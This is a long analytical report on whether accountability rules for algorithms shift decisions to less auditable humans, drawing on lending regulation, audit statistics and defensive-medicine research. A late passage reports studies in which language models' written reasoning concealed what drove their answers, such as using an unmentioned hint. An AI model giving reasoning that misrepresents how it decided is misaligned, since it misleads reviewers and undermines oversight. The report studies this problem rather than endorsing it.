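# Do explanation and accountability rules for algorithms push decisions back to less auditable humans?

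## The question, the terms and how to test the claim

Explanation and accountability rules for algorithms are laws and policies that require organisations to explain the decisions they make with software, open those decisions to inspection, or answer for them when they go wrong. They cover areas such as credit, hiring, welfare benefits, school grades and medical care. Some apply whether a person or software makes the decision, and others apply only when software does. Critics warn that rules aimed only at software can backfire, because an organisation can escape them by giving decisions back to its staff, whose reasoning is usually harder to inspect than a formula.

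### One refusal, two records

A US lender that refuses someone a car loan must send an adverse action notice, which gives the main reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant how to obtain them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces this duty, explains what counts as a reason in an official commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* treats statistical scores and human assessments separately.

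Suppose a scoring model made the decision. It gave the applicant points for income, time at the current address, recent borrowing and the age of the car, and the total fell short of the pass mark. The lender must name factors that the model scored. It may not leave out a principal one, even if the applicant may not see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. It can pick the factors by a fixed procedure, for example taking those on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among people who only just passed.

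The CFPB's regulation also requires the lender to keep the application, and any recorded information it used, for 25 months. For a purely computerised decision, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows the lender to keep just the items that staff entered into the system. With those items and the same version of the model, an examiner can run the application again and get the same score. The examiner can also lengthen only the address history to see whether the refusal becomes an approval, or run ten thousand old applications and compare groups. But the comment doesn't mention keeping the model, and without it an examiner can't run these tests.

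Suppose a loan officer read the same application and refused it. The notice must name the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed, and it may be word for word the same. In neither case does the lender have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant. The file holds the application, the credit report and perhaps a note, but no record of how much weight the officer gave each item or whether the applicant's manner at the desk mattered. An examiner who asks must rely on the officer's memory. Examiners can still test officers to some extent by comparing one officer's approvals across hundreds of applicants. Researchers disagree about how wide the gap between people and algorithms is. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* finds that AI does little worse than people, or better, while Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision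 making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms.

### Auditability, explanation and accountability

In this report, auditability means how easily an outsider can reconstruct how a decision was made and test it for error or bias. Writers on AI usually define the word only for machines. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as a property of an AI system, made up of the features and processes that let an auditor trace the system's data and decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to autonomous software agents, whose actions authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify. Neither definition fits a loan officer. Because the warning compares officers with software, this report needs a definition that covers both.

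An explanation duty is a legal or organisational requirement, such as the adverse action notice, to give reasons for a decision to the person it affects or to a regulator. Accountability goes further than explanation. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For the car loan, the lender is the actor and a bank examiner or a court is the forum. A lender that tests its own model and keeps the results to itself has no forum. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes the same problem with developers who examine their own systems, because they supply the information, judge it and decide what to do about it.

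A duty to explain covers one decision at a time, while an audit usually covers many. Suppose a lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 30 of every 100 from another. The impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.5, well under the common warning line of 0.8. Every refused applicant may still have a truthful letter that gives length of residence as the reason, and no single letter shows the gap. Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that telling a person why a system denied a welfare benefit may not reveal bias in the data behind it. Conversely, approval rates can look even across groups while one applicant loses a loan over a stranger's debt in the credit file, an error the letter lets the applicant catch.

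Some US states have recently moved towards rules that apply to one decision at a time. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, and the law firm Jackson Lewis describes the change as a move from system-focused compliance to accountability for each decision. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports a similar shift across several states. This matters for the warning because software is easier to inspect than people mainly when it can be tested in bulk, whereas a loan officer can give reasons for a single decision almost as well as a model can.

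### Four steps that all have to hold

Two months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, Wallace and Castro (2018), in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*, a paper from a think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, predicted that its limits on fully automated decisions would lead to "humans making unfair and unreasonable decisions" without help from algorithms. They also predicted that a duty to explain would push firms towards simpler and less accurate models, which is a different outcome and, for auditability, close to the opposite one. Their remedy was to fit scrutiny to the seriousness of a decision and ignore who or what makes it. All of this was forecast. To test it against what organisations have done since, it helps to break the claim up:

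1. A demand to explain, audit or answer for decisions falls on algorithms and spares people who make the same decisions.
2. Organisations respond by changing who decides.
3. The new process is less auditable than the old one.
4. Oversight is worse overall.

In US lending, some demands apply equally to models and loan officers, while others apply only to models. The notice duty binds the lender whether a model or an officer refused the loan, so a lender can't escape it by switching. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other bank regulators in April 2026, applies only to models. It describes how a bank should validate a model, normally before first use, compare its outputs with what later happened, monitor it, and keep an inventory and documentation. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method, so it doesn't cover an officer's judgement.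 The guidance puts only mild pressure on banks to switch to officers, because it is not binding and a bank that departs from it faces no supervisory criticism for that alone.

The number of abandoned algorithms is weak evidence of whether organisations then change who decides. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that had drawn calls for their removal. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, mostly by choice and less often because a court or a new law forced them to. Carnegie UK (2022), with the research group Data Justice Lab, reviewed 61 cancelled public-sector systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Neither study can show how often a rule leads an organisation to drop an algorithm, because the researchers selected algorithms that had already been challenged or cancelled.

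Abandonment also includes more than a return to human decision. In a return to human decision, an organisation stops using an algorithm for a decision and has people make it instead. When Twitter dropped the algorithm that cropped users' photographs, its staff did not take over the cropping. It is hard to find out why owners abandon algorithms, because few of those that Johnson and colleagues studied gave public reasons, and the researchers suspect commercial reasons that no public source mentions.

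A fair comparison of auditability sets human decisions against the algorithm as it actually ran, which may be nothing like the rerunnable credit model above. Several of the algorithms in the cases that Johnson and colleagues collected were nearly closed to inspection. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public heard of it. Jordan's government will not release the poverty indicators it uses to target cash payments. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes. Nobody in the state could tell one of them why, and that person asked for the old human assessments back. A nurse who fills in and signs a checklist might well leave a better audit trail than that algorithm did.

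### Four ways to respond

An organisation that is required to explain or account for its algorithm can return decisions to humans, but it also has other options, and these have quite different effects on what an outsider can inspect.

An organisation can put a person in front of the algorithm and change little else. In this nominal human review, someone formally approves the output but rarely examines or changes it. The incentive to do this is strongest under laws with a human-involvement threshold, where duties no longer apply once a person is sufficiently involved. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect firms to add such "human veneers" to argue that a system falls outside the EU's AI Act, though they concede that little documentation of this exists so far. Even well-meaning reviewers may add little. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight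 of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews evidence that people typically defer to automated tools, and that explanations of the output do not improve their oversight.

From outside, nominal review is easy to mistake for a real return to human decisions, because a person's name is on the decision in both cases. *Humanwashing* (2026) proposes testing for the difference by asking what effect the person has. A reviewer who changes one output in a thousand is probably a formality, but a careful reviewer of a very good model might change just as few. Telling these apart requires looking at the cases the model got wrong.

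The organisation can instead switch to a simpler model. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* suggests that the credit notice rules have made lenders more cautious and may steer them towards models that are easier to interpret. Wallace and Castro count this as harm because they think accuracy and transparency trade off against each other. That may be true in a given case, but an outsider can inspect the simpler model more easily. The switch may therefore reduce accuracy, but it doesn't support a warning about less auditable humans. Firms can also fake the switch. Yew and colleagues describe firms wrapping a complex system in ordinary rule-based software so that the whole system looks exempt, which they call "reverse AI washing".

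The remaining response is to keep the algorithm and do what the rule asks. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders do this. Lenders rank models by risk, check whether each input is a stand-in for race or sex, and test the riskiest models for disparities between groups. If they find one, many look for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller gap, most often by removing one input at a time and retraining. Interviewees said lenders do this work far more because of routine examinations by regulators than because of lawsuits. They also said firms mostly tested for race and sex, though the law protects other groups, because regulators seemed content with that.

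### The arithmetic of net effect

An organisation with many decisions to make may respond in several ways at once, keeping some decisions on an audited algorithm and handing others to staff. Whether the rule has then done harm depends on how many decisions move and on how much worse the oversight of those decisions is. Let *b* be the share of bad decisions, meaning wrong or biased ones, that somebody detected before the rule. Let *a* be the share detected among decisions that stay with the audited algorithm, *h* the share detected among those that move to people, and *s* the share of decisions that moves. Detection after the rule is

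(1 − *s*)*a* + *sh*

Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *s* gives the break-even share:

*s* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *h*)

With the invented values *b* = 30%, *a* = 60%, *h* = 10% and *s* = 40%, detection after the rule is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. This is up from 30% before the rule, even though 40% of decisions moved to people, whose mistakes are detected only 10% of the time. The break-even share is 30/50, so on this measure the rule backfires only if more than 60% of decisions move. The table keeps *b* at 30% and *s* at 40% and varies *a* and *h*.

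| Invented case | *a* | *h* | Detection afterwards | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong audit, people hard to inspect | 60% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Weak audit, people hard to inspect | 40% | 10% | 28% | 33% |
| Strong audit, people easier to inspect | 60% | 25% | 46% | 86% |
| Audit that finds nothing new | 30% | 10% | 22% | 0% |

The quality of the audit matters as much as the number of decisions that move. If a rule produces paperwork but no new findings, moving even a few decisions to people who are harder to audit lowers detection. But if people's decisions are at least as open to detection as the algorithm's were before the rule (*h* is no lower than *b*), a working audit cannot backfire in this sense, however many decisions move.

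Nominal human review needs its own term in the calculation. Suppose decisions reviewed this way escape the audit and bad ones are detected at the old rate of 30%. If people actually make 20% of decisions and another 20% get a nominal reviewer, detection is 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 44%, a little better than if people made all 40%. The 30% is too high if the reviewer's signature prevents outsiders from seeing that an algorithm is involved.

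The formula also assumes that people and the algorithm make bad decisions equally often, and dropping that assumption changes the result. Suppose the algorithm gets 10% of its decisions wrong and people get 20% of theirs wrong. Before the rule, the algorithm makes all 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong, of which inspectors find 3 and miss 7. After the rule, the algorithm makes 60 decisions and gets 6 wrong, of which inspectors find 3.6 on average. People make the other 40 and get 8 wrong, of which inspectors find 0.8 on average. The detection rate rises from 30% to 31%, but the number of bad decisions that inspectors miss also rises, from 7 to 9.6. If people err less often than the algorithm, dropping the assumption shifts the result in the opposite direction.

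Oversight takes more than detection, because somebody also has to correct the decision and the organisation needs a reason to do so. At the lenders Black and colleagues studied, the fair-lending team could find a disparity and a fairer model, and an executive could still decide that switching models was not worth the cost.

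## Whether human decisions are harder to audit than algorithmic ones

The warning that these rules will push decisions back to humans assumes that people are harder to audit than algorithms. Much policy assumes the opposite. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Judges and officials who make such decisions do not have to meet that condition. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues call this a double standard.

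### The reasons people give

The reasons a person gives for a decision don't describe the mental process that produced it. A loan officer can name one or two factors in the file, but a hunch or a first impression may have mattered more, and the officer may not know it. On lending, Zerilli and colleagues cite only a researcher's remark that a well-groomed applicant does better than a dishevelled one. They have stronger evidence on judges, from a review of psychological research that found prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors to a similar degree, however hard both try to be impartial. A judge may also decide which result is fair and then search the precedents for a justification.

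Laboratory experiments show that the reasons people give for their behavior can differ from the real ones. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes older experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The subjects kept denying that the other people had influenced them, however the experimenters asked.

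The volunteers in these experiments made quick choices with little at stake, and neither experiment measured how often a loan officer's stated reasons are wrong. But the experiments show that an honest account can be false without the speaker or the listener noticing, so an examiner can't treat an officer's explanation as a record of the decision. People seem to overlook this. Young (2022), summarising psychological research for the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' view that the public demands more explanation from algorithms than from people because it wrongly believes it understands how people decide.

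Zerilli and colleagues accept a right to explanation, and want algorithms to give the kind of reasons that people give, such as which factors counted and how heavily, or what change would have reversed the result. A car insurer might tell a customer that driving less at night would have lowered their rate. Demands to see a system's inner workings go further, and could keep accurate tools out of use. Like Wallace and Castro, Zerilli and colleagues think the stakes of a decision should set the level of scrutiny. They allow one exception, which is that a regulator could fairly hold algorithms to a higher standard if they become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

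### What a stored model makes possible

Zerilli and colleagues compare explanations of single decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues ask how a court could find out whether an employer discriminated, and they think algorithms have a clear advantage there.

If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, nobody can tell from those hires whether it passed over an equally qualified woman. Larger studies can find discrimination across many employers. In one, researchers sent matching résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview than those with African-American-sounding names. That is strong evidence about employers in general, but it can't establish which employers discriminated or why one of them rejected a particular applicant.

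An investigator can change one characteristic of an applicant and run the hiring algorithm again to see whether the applicant would have got the job. Reading the code would not show this. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from past data. The screener follows mechanically from choices people made for the trainer, so investigators need a record of those choices as well as the screener.

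| Record | What an investigator can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome the trainer predicts | Whether the firm really values that outcome | A firm selects for punctuality but has never considered it in promotions |
| The inputs available to the trainer | Whether the firm gathered better data on some groups | A firm collects rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, and none of two-year colleges |
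| The past cases in the training data | Whether earlier bias shaped the sample | A manager hired only women who interviewed badly, so the data understate how well women perform |
| The training procedure | Whether the firm deliberately built a poor screener | An outsider trains a new screener on the same data and gets much better predictions |

Most of this cannot be done with a manager who says that a candidate "seemed like a good worker". But the records help only if someone keeps them, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that unregulated algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now. Systems that retrain constantly, such as those that place online advertisements, may leave no copy of the version that made a particular decision. Vendors that sell scoring tools to public agencies often refuse to reveal how the tools work.

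### Auditing a gap of five percentage points

Suppose a bank's loan officers approve 50% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. An examiner who has only the decisions must first rule out chance. By the usual convention, the examiner accepts a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of cases needed from each group is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

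where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group. The number falls quickly as the gap widens.

| Approval rates | Impact ratio | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 9,800 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 384 |
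| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 90 |

An examiner can catch a badly biased officer within a few months, but a mildly biased one can go undetected for years. An officer who decides 200 applications a year from each group would take nearly eight years to decide the 1,560 per group needed to detect mild bias. Pooling twenty such officers provides that many in under five months, but the result then describes the bank and doesn't show which officers are biased. A ratio of 0.90 is also above the common warning line of 0.8, so a routine check would not flag it.

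Even a gap between groups that chance can't explain may have an innocent cause, such as a difference in income. Adjusting for income and debts takes still more cases. Paired testing, in which investigators send in matched applicants who differ in one trait, avoids this problem, but each application costs money and the method can't test officers' past decisions.

If a model had made the decisions and the bank had kept it, the examiner could change the recorded group from B to A in the old files, leave everything else the same, and run the model again. This compares each file with itself, so chance differences between applicants don't affect the result. If even one refusal becomes an approval, the model uses the group.

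Usually nothing will flip, because lenders don't normally give a model the applicant's race or sex, but the five-point gap may remain. Perhaps the model deducts points for a short time at the current address, and people in group B move house more often. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that a model that isn't given race or sex may still rely on a stand-in. The examiner can look for one by giving every applicant the same address history and rerunning the files. If the gap shrinks from five points to one, address history accounts for most of it. The rerun can't show whether the lender is entitled to use address history, which depends on the law and on how well that history predicts repayment. The lender can observe repayment only for people it approved.

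If the bank has deleted the model, which US lending rules do not rule out, the examiner can only compare approval rates and needs 1,560 cases per group, as with the officers. A deleted model is harder to audit than an officer, because the examiner can still question the officer.

### Are the two equally opaque?

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* identifies two premises in Zerilli and colleagues' argument. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from people. Critics have attacked both premises.

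Peters denies that people and AI are equally opaque, because people tend to live up to the reasons they give. When participants in the photograph experiment chose again between the same faces, they kept picking the face they had defended, not the one they had originally chosen. Another team misled people about their answers to a political question. Many adopted the false answer, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had argued for it. On this view, an officer who attributes a refusal to a short address history will tend to apply that reason from then on, which makes later decisions easier to predict. Software that explains an opaque model has no such effect, because it can't change the model. It might keep giving a defendant's age as the reason when the model relied on ethnicity, until a programmer notices.

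The experiments support this for future decisions. But auditors examine past decisions, and the participants' reasons for the original choice were still false. Keeping to a false reason could even mislead an auditor. If an officer refused the first applicant out of prejudice, blamed the address history and then applied that reason consistently, the file would appear to show a sound policy. Peters also infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons, because accusations of inconsistency are rare. That is weak evidence in lending, where a refused applicant sees only one of the officer's decisions. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent, and knows of no study that directly compares how well human and software explanations predict later decisions.

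Lawyers have a separate worry about explanation software, which typically makes small changes to one applicant's data, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the pattern. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call the resulting explanations "insincere-by-design", because the software produces them after the fact and they need not be the model's actual reasons. Several formulas may also fit the same refusal. The explanations are a poor guide to action too, because an applicant who pays off a card after the explanation mentioned card debt may be refused again. Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees, and would rather accept any loss of accuracy openly. That loss may be small, since Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*,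 notes that empirical studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

Their criticism applies to explanations given to individuals, not to bulk audits. An opaque model may be easy to test for bias even if no one can give a refused applicant a true reason for its decision.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people, and argue that they should be. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know about the software's design as well as the false reading. Some image-recognition networks rely on combinations of pixel values that ordinary words can't describe, so their decisions can't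 be explained with the kind of reasons people give. People also choose how to build algorithms, which gives them more responsibility for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost, and that more transparency is feasible with algorithms than with people.

This defence of the double standard supports much of the critics' warning. If algorithms must meet a higher standard because inspectors can examine them more closely, an organisation that switches to people makes its decisions harder to inspect. Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that other considerations can override their default, but they don't discuss this one. A standard that depends on the stakes would be the same for people and algorithms, so it would give organisations no reason to switch. It would still require different evidence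 from each, such as reruns for models and paired tests for officers.

### Questions, penalties, appeals and scale

There are other reasons for applying looser rules to human decision-makers. An examiner can question a loan officer, a bank can fire one, and an applicant can ask a manager to overrule one. A single model can also repeat the same mistake across a whole country.

An examiner can question an officer to learn facts that may not be in the file, such as that a phone call to the employer went unanswered. But the photograph experiment suggests that sincere answers about motives can be wrong.

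Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them to do wrong, and that machines have no such motives. This reply leaves out the firm that owns the machine. That firm can choose a cheap model, ignore a known bias or hide a bad test result, and fines can influence those choices.

Appeals don't make human decisions easier to audit than algorithmic ones, since a manager can reconsider a model's refusal as easily as a person's. Zerilli and colleagues note that higher courts rarely disturb a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that committees guarantee good reasons, and cite an experiment in which a stranger asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. Kleinberg and colleagues report that 60% of people agreed when the stranger gave no reason and 93% when the stranger gave an empty one ("because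 I have to make copies"). But when the stranger had twenty pages to copy instead of five, the empty reason worked about as well as none. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about committees, whose members usually have more at stake than a short wait.

Zerilli and colleagues answer the point about scale by noting that a supreme court or a head of government also affects millions, and that greater impact simply means higher stakes. Scale also helps the examiner. If a model with the five-point gap handles 100,000 applications a year from each group, group B loses 5,000 approvals a year, against 10 for a single officer with the same bias and 200 applications from each group. But the model produces the 1,560 cases per group that an examiner needs in less than six days. If a lender spread the same applications across 500 equally biased officers, the total harm would be the same, and an examiner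 would take years to identify any one of them.

In many real decisions, software advises a person who decides. Buijsman argues that this can be acceptable even with an opaque system, so long as the person can explain the final decision without referring to the software. In one experiment that Buijsman reviews, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. A recruiter who has mostly followed the software can still write a plausible reason for each rejection, and may believe it, which makes it harder to verify that Buijsman's condition has been met. Keeping a record of both the software's output and the recruiter's choice would at least show where the recruiter overrode the software.

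### Secrecy that owners choose

A model that an examiner could in principle rerun may be inaccessible because its owner wants to keep it secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat this as a conflict of interest. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different aims, and that person can't easily check what they do. Cofone and Strandburg regard agencies, and to some extent companies, as agents of the public when they make decisions about people. These organisations usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would otherwise game the system or competitors would copy it. Either may be true, but secrecy also hides bias and careless design.

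Cofone and Strandburg would start disclosure with how often the system is wrong, in which direction, and for which groups, since that information is safe to publish. A lender might wrongly refuse far more good borrowers than it wrongly approves bad ones, or make most of its mistakes on one group. Such strong imbalances would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the lender would have to rebut it. Disclosure could then come in stages, with a regulator seeing more than the public or competitors.

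A regulator could also apply this test to human decisions, by calculating the same error rates for a bank's loan officers and demanding an explanation on the same terms. That would weaken the bank's incentive to switch from models back to officers. However, the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals are hard to count whether an officer or a model made them.

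### Large language models

An organisation can also have a large language model read an application, recommend a decision and write out its reasoning step by step. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) says this looks promising for decisions that need explaining because, if the text reflects how the model reached its answer, a reviewer can follow it and object.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer. In experiments that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, researchers put a hint about the answer into a question, and models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Other researchers found that models kept producing reasoning long after the answer was fixed. The photograph experiment had a similar result with people. The reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie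 to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which the reasoning of three models trained to reason at length was substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one multiple-choice test. A model may need little reasoning to recommend a refusal, so its written reasons could be less reliable there.

An examiner can test a model's stated reasons repeatedly because the model, unlike an officer, does not remember earlier tests. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that changes the factors the written reasoning called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if the stated reason is a short address history, the examiner lengthens the history and runs the application again. The paper also suggests training models on such tests so that their reasons match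 their behaviour. That would give software something like the link between reasons and later conduct that Peters finds only in people.

Rerunning an application gives less consistent results with a language model than with a credit score, because the model may answer differently each time. If it approves an application in seven runs out of ten, and in four out of ten under a different name, chance could easily explain the difference. The examiner has to pool many runs over many files, which is still far quicker than waiting eight years for an officer's decisions. Stand-ins for race or sex are also harder to isolate. A scorecard has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model reads the whole application, and changing the name leaves the school, clubs and writing style unchanged, which can also be stand-ins.

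Organisations also need to keep more records. To repeat a decision, an examiner needs the exact version of the model, its settings, its instructions and every document it read. Many organisations rent their models from vendors that can update or withdraw them at any time. A model that works as an agent may also search the web or query databases before it decides, and the same search may return different results a month later. If the organisation kept only the recommendation and the written reasons, the examiner can compare approval rates but can't test whether the reasons were true.

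## Defensive medicine: how doctors respond to liability

Medicine has decades of evidence on how fear of blame changes professionals' decisions when a mistake can get them sued. Malpractice liability, the duty to compensate a patient for harm caused by careless treatment, applies whether or not the doctor used an algorithm, so this evidence can't show what happens when a rule burdens software and spares people. Recent experiments have extended the research to doctors who have advice from an AI system.

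### How liability works, and two ways to avoid it

A patient who sues must normally prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, compare how the United States and Germany decide whether the doctor fell short. In the United States, each side hires its own medical experts, and a lay jury decides which to believe. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter. Courts in both countries used to ask mainly whether the doctor had followed customary practice, but they now lean towards asking what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances.

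A doctor who fears a legal claim may make a defensive decision, which protects the doctor from blame when another option would serve the patient better. Relias Media's *Defensive medicine comes at a high cost to doctors* describes the two usual types. In assurance behaviour, the doctor does more than the patient needs so that the file shows thorough care, for instance by ordering a scan for a headache that is almost certainly harmless. In avoidance behaviour, the doctor avoids legal risk, for instance by no longer performing an operation that often has complications or by turning away frail patients.

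Defensive medicine can hurt patients. Needless CT scans expose them to radiation, and doctors who avoid legal risk can leave an area without a service. *Defensive medicine among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands* gives an extreme example from Chester County, Pennsylvania. The legal climate had left a hospital there short of neurotrauma surgeons, and at least two patients died as a result during hour-long ambulance trips to the next county.

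The psychologists Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer have described the same habit among managers, who pass over the option they think best for their organisation and pick one that is easier to defend if it fails. A manager who drops a sound algorithm for fear of a newspaper story would be making a defensive decision.

### What doctors say they do

The best-known survey of defensive medicine dates from 2003, when Pennsylvania was in an insurance crisis. Several insurers had left the state. According to HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*, the price of a general surgeon's standard policy at the largest insurer had risen from $33,684 in 2000 to $72,518. David Studdert and colleagues sent questionnaires to doctors in six often-sued specialties, including obstetrics, neurosurgery and emergency medicine, and 824 of them (65%) replied.

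KevinMD's *Over 90 percent of physicians admit to practicing defensive medicine* (2005) quotes a survey in which 93% of doctors said they practised defensive medicine and 92% reported assurance behaviour. Of those who gave details of their most recent defensive act, 43% described a scan or other imaging that the patient did not clinically need. In the previous three years, 42% of the doctors had taken steps to restrict their practice, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications.

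A later national survey of US neurosurgeons, *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, found that 72% ordered imaging purely to protect themselves. It also describes how defensive imaging reinforces itself. Once most surgeons scan every patient with back pain, scanning becomes normal practice, and a surgeon who relies on a careful examination looks careless.

### What happens when the threat shrinks

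Surveys record what doctors believe about their own motives, and the photograph experiment is a reason to be wary of those beliefs. Economists have looked instead at what doctors do when the law changes. In the 1980s many US states passed reforms that made malpractice suits less costly for doctors, for instance by capping the damages a court can award. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used records of all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, and compared how hospital spending on them changed in states with and without reform. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors cut spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, which suggests that the extra care doctors had given out of fear of being sued did little for patients.

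States that passed reforms may differ from other states in ways that also affect spending. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, made a cleaner comparison using the US Military Health System, where the right to sue depends on who the patient is and where they are treated.

| Patient | Treated on a military base | Treated at a civilian facility |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty service member | Cannot sue | Can sue |
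| Dependant or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Comparing active-duty patients on and off base would mix the effect of lawsuits with other differences between the hospitals. Dependants and retirees can sue in both places, so comparing their care on and off base shows the effect of those other differences. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hospital stay costs 3% less on base for dependants and 8% less for active-duty patients. Then 3 points of the active-duty gap reflect the hospitals, and the other 5 reflect the missing right to sue. Frakes and Gruber also used closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients from places where they could not sue to places where they could.

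Both methods produced similar results. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and patients did no worse on any outcome Frakes and Gruber could measure. They call the evidence suggestive. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the US economics research body that circulated the study, reports that diagnostic testing fell by 22%, so the defensive care was mostly in diagnosis. It also notes that military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other doctors, and that service members are healthier than most patients.

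Other studies of damage caps have found much smaller effects. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* summarises work by Paik, Black and Hyman on nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending per Medicare patient did not change significantly, while spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5%. Paik and colleagues also re-examined the caps of the 1980s. Using control variables like Kessler and McClellan's, they found a similar drop in spending, but it shrank to near zero when they added more controls.

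The size of the effect also depends on the service. *The Impact of State Tort Reforms on Imaging Utilization* found that caps on damages for pain and suffering lowered the probability that a primary care doctor would order an X-ray by only 1%. George Washington University's *Evidence That Legal Reforms Which Reduce Malpractice Risk Decrease Defensive Medicine* (2018) describes a study of 36,647 physicians that found strong evidence that caps reduced use of an expensive invasive heart test. The caps in that study came from the same 2002 to 2005 wave that Paik and colleagues examined, so doctors may have cut back on one test while doing more overall.

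### Why the estimates disagree

The findings differ partly because the survey measured how many doctors practice defensive medicine, while spending studies measure how much it costs. A doctor who orders one needless scan a year counts toward the 93%. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites a study in which 28% of doctors' orders, and 13% of costs, were judged at least partly defensive. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* reports that 2.9% of inpatient costs were purely defensive. It also cites an estimate of 2.8% of costs, or $55 billion, for the whole US health system in 2008. In addition, Studdert's respondents worked in the riskiest specialties in a crisis year, and some may have wanted to show how much harm lawsuits did.

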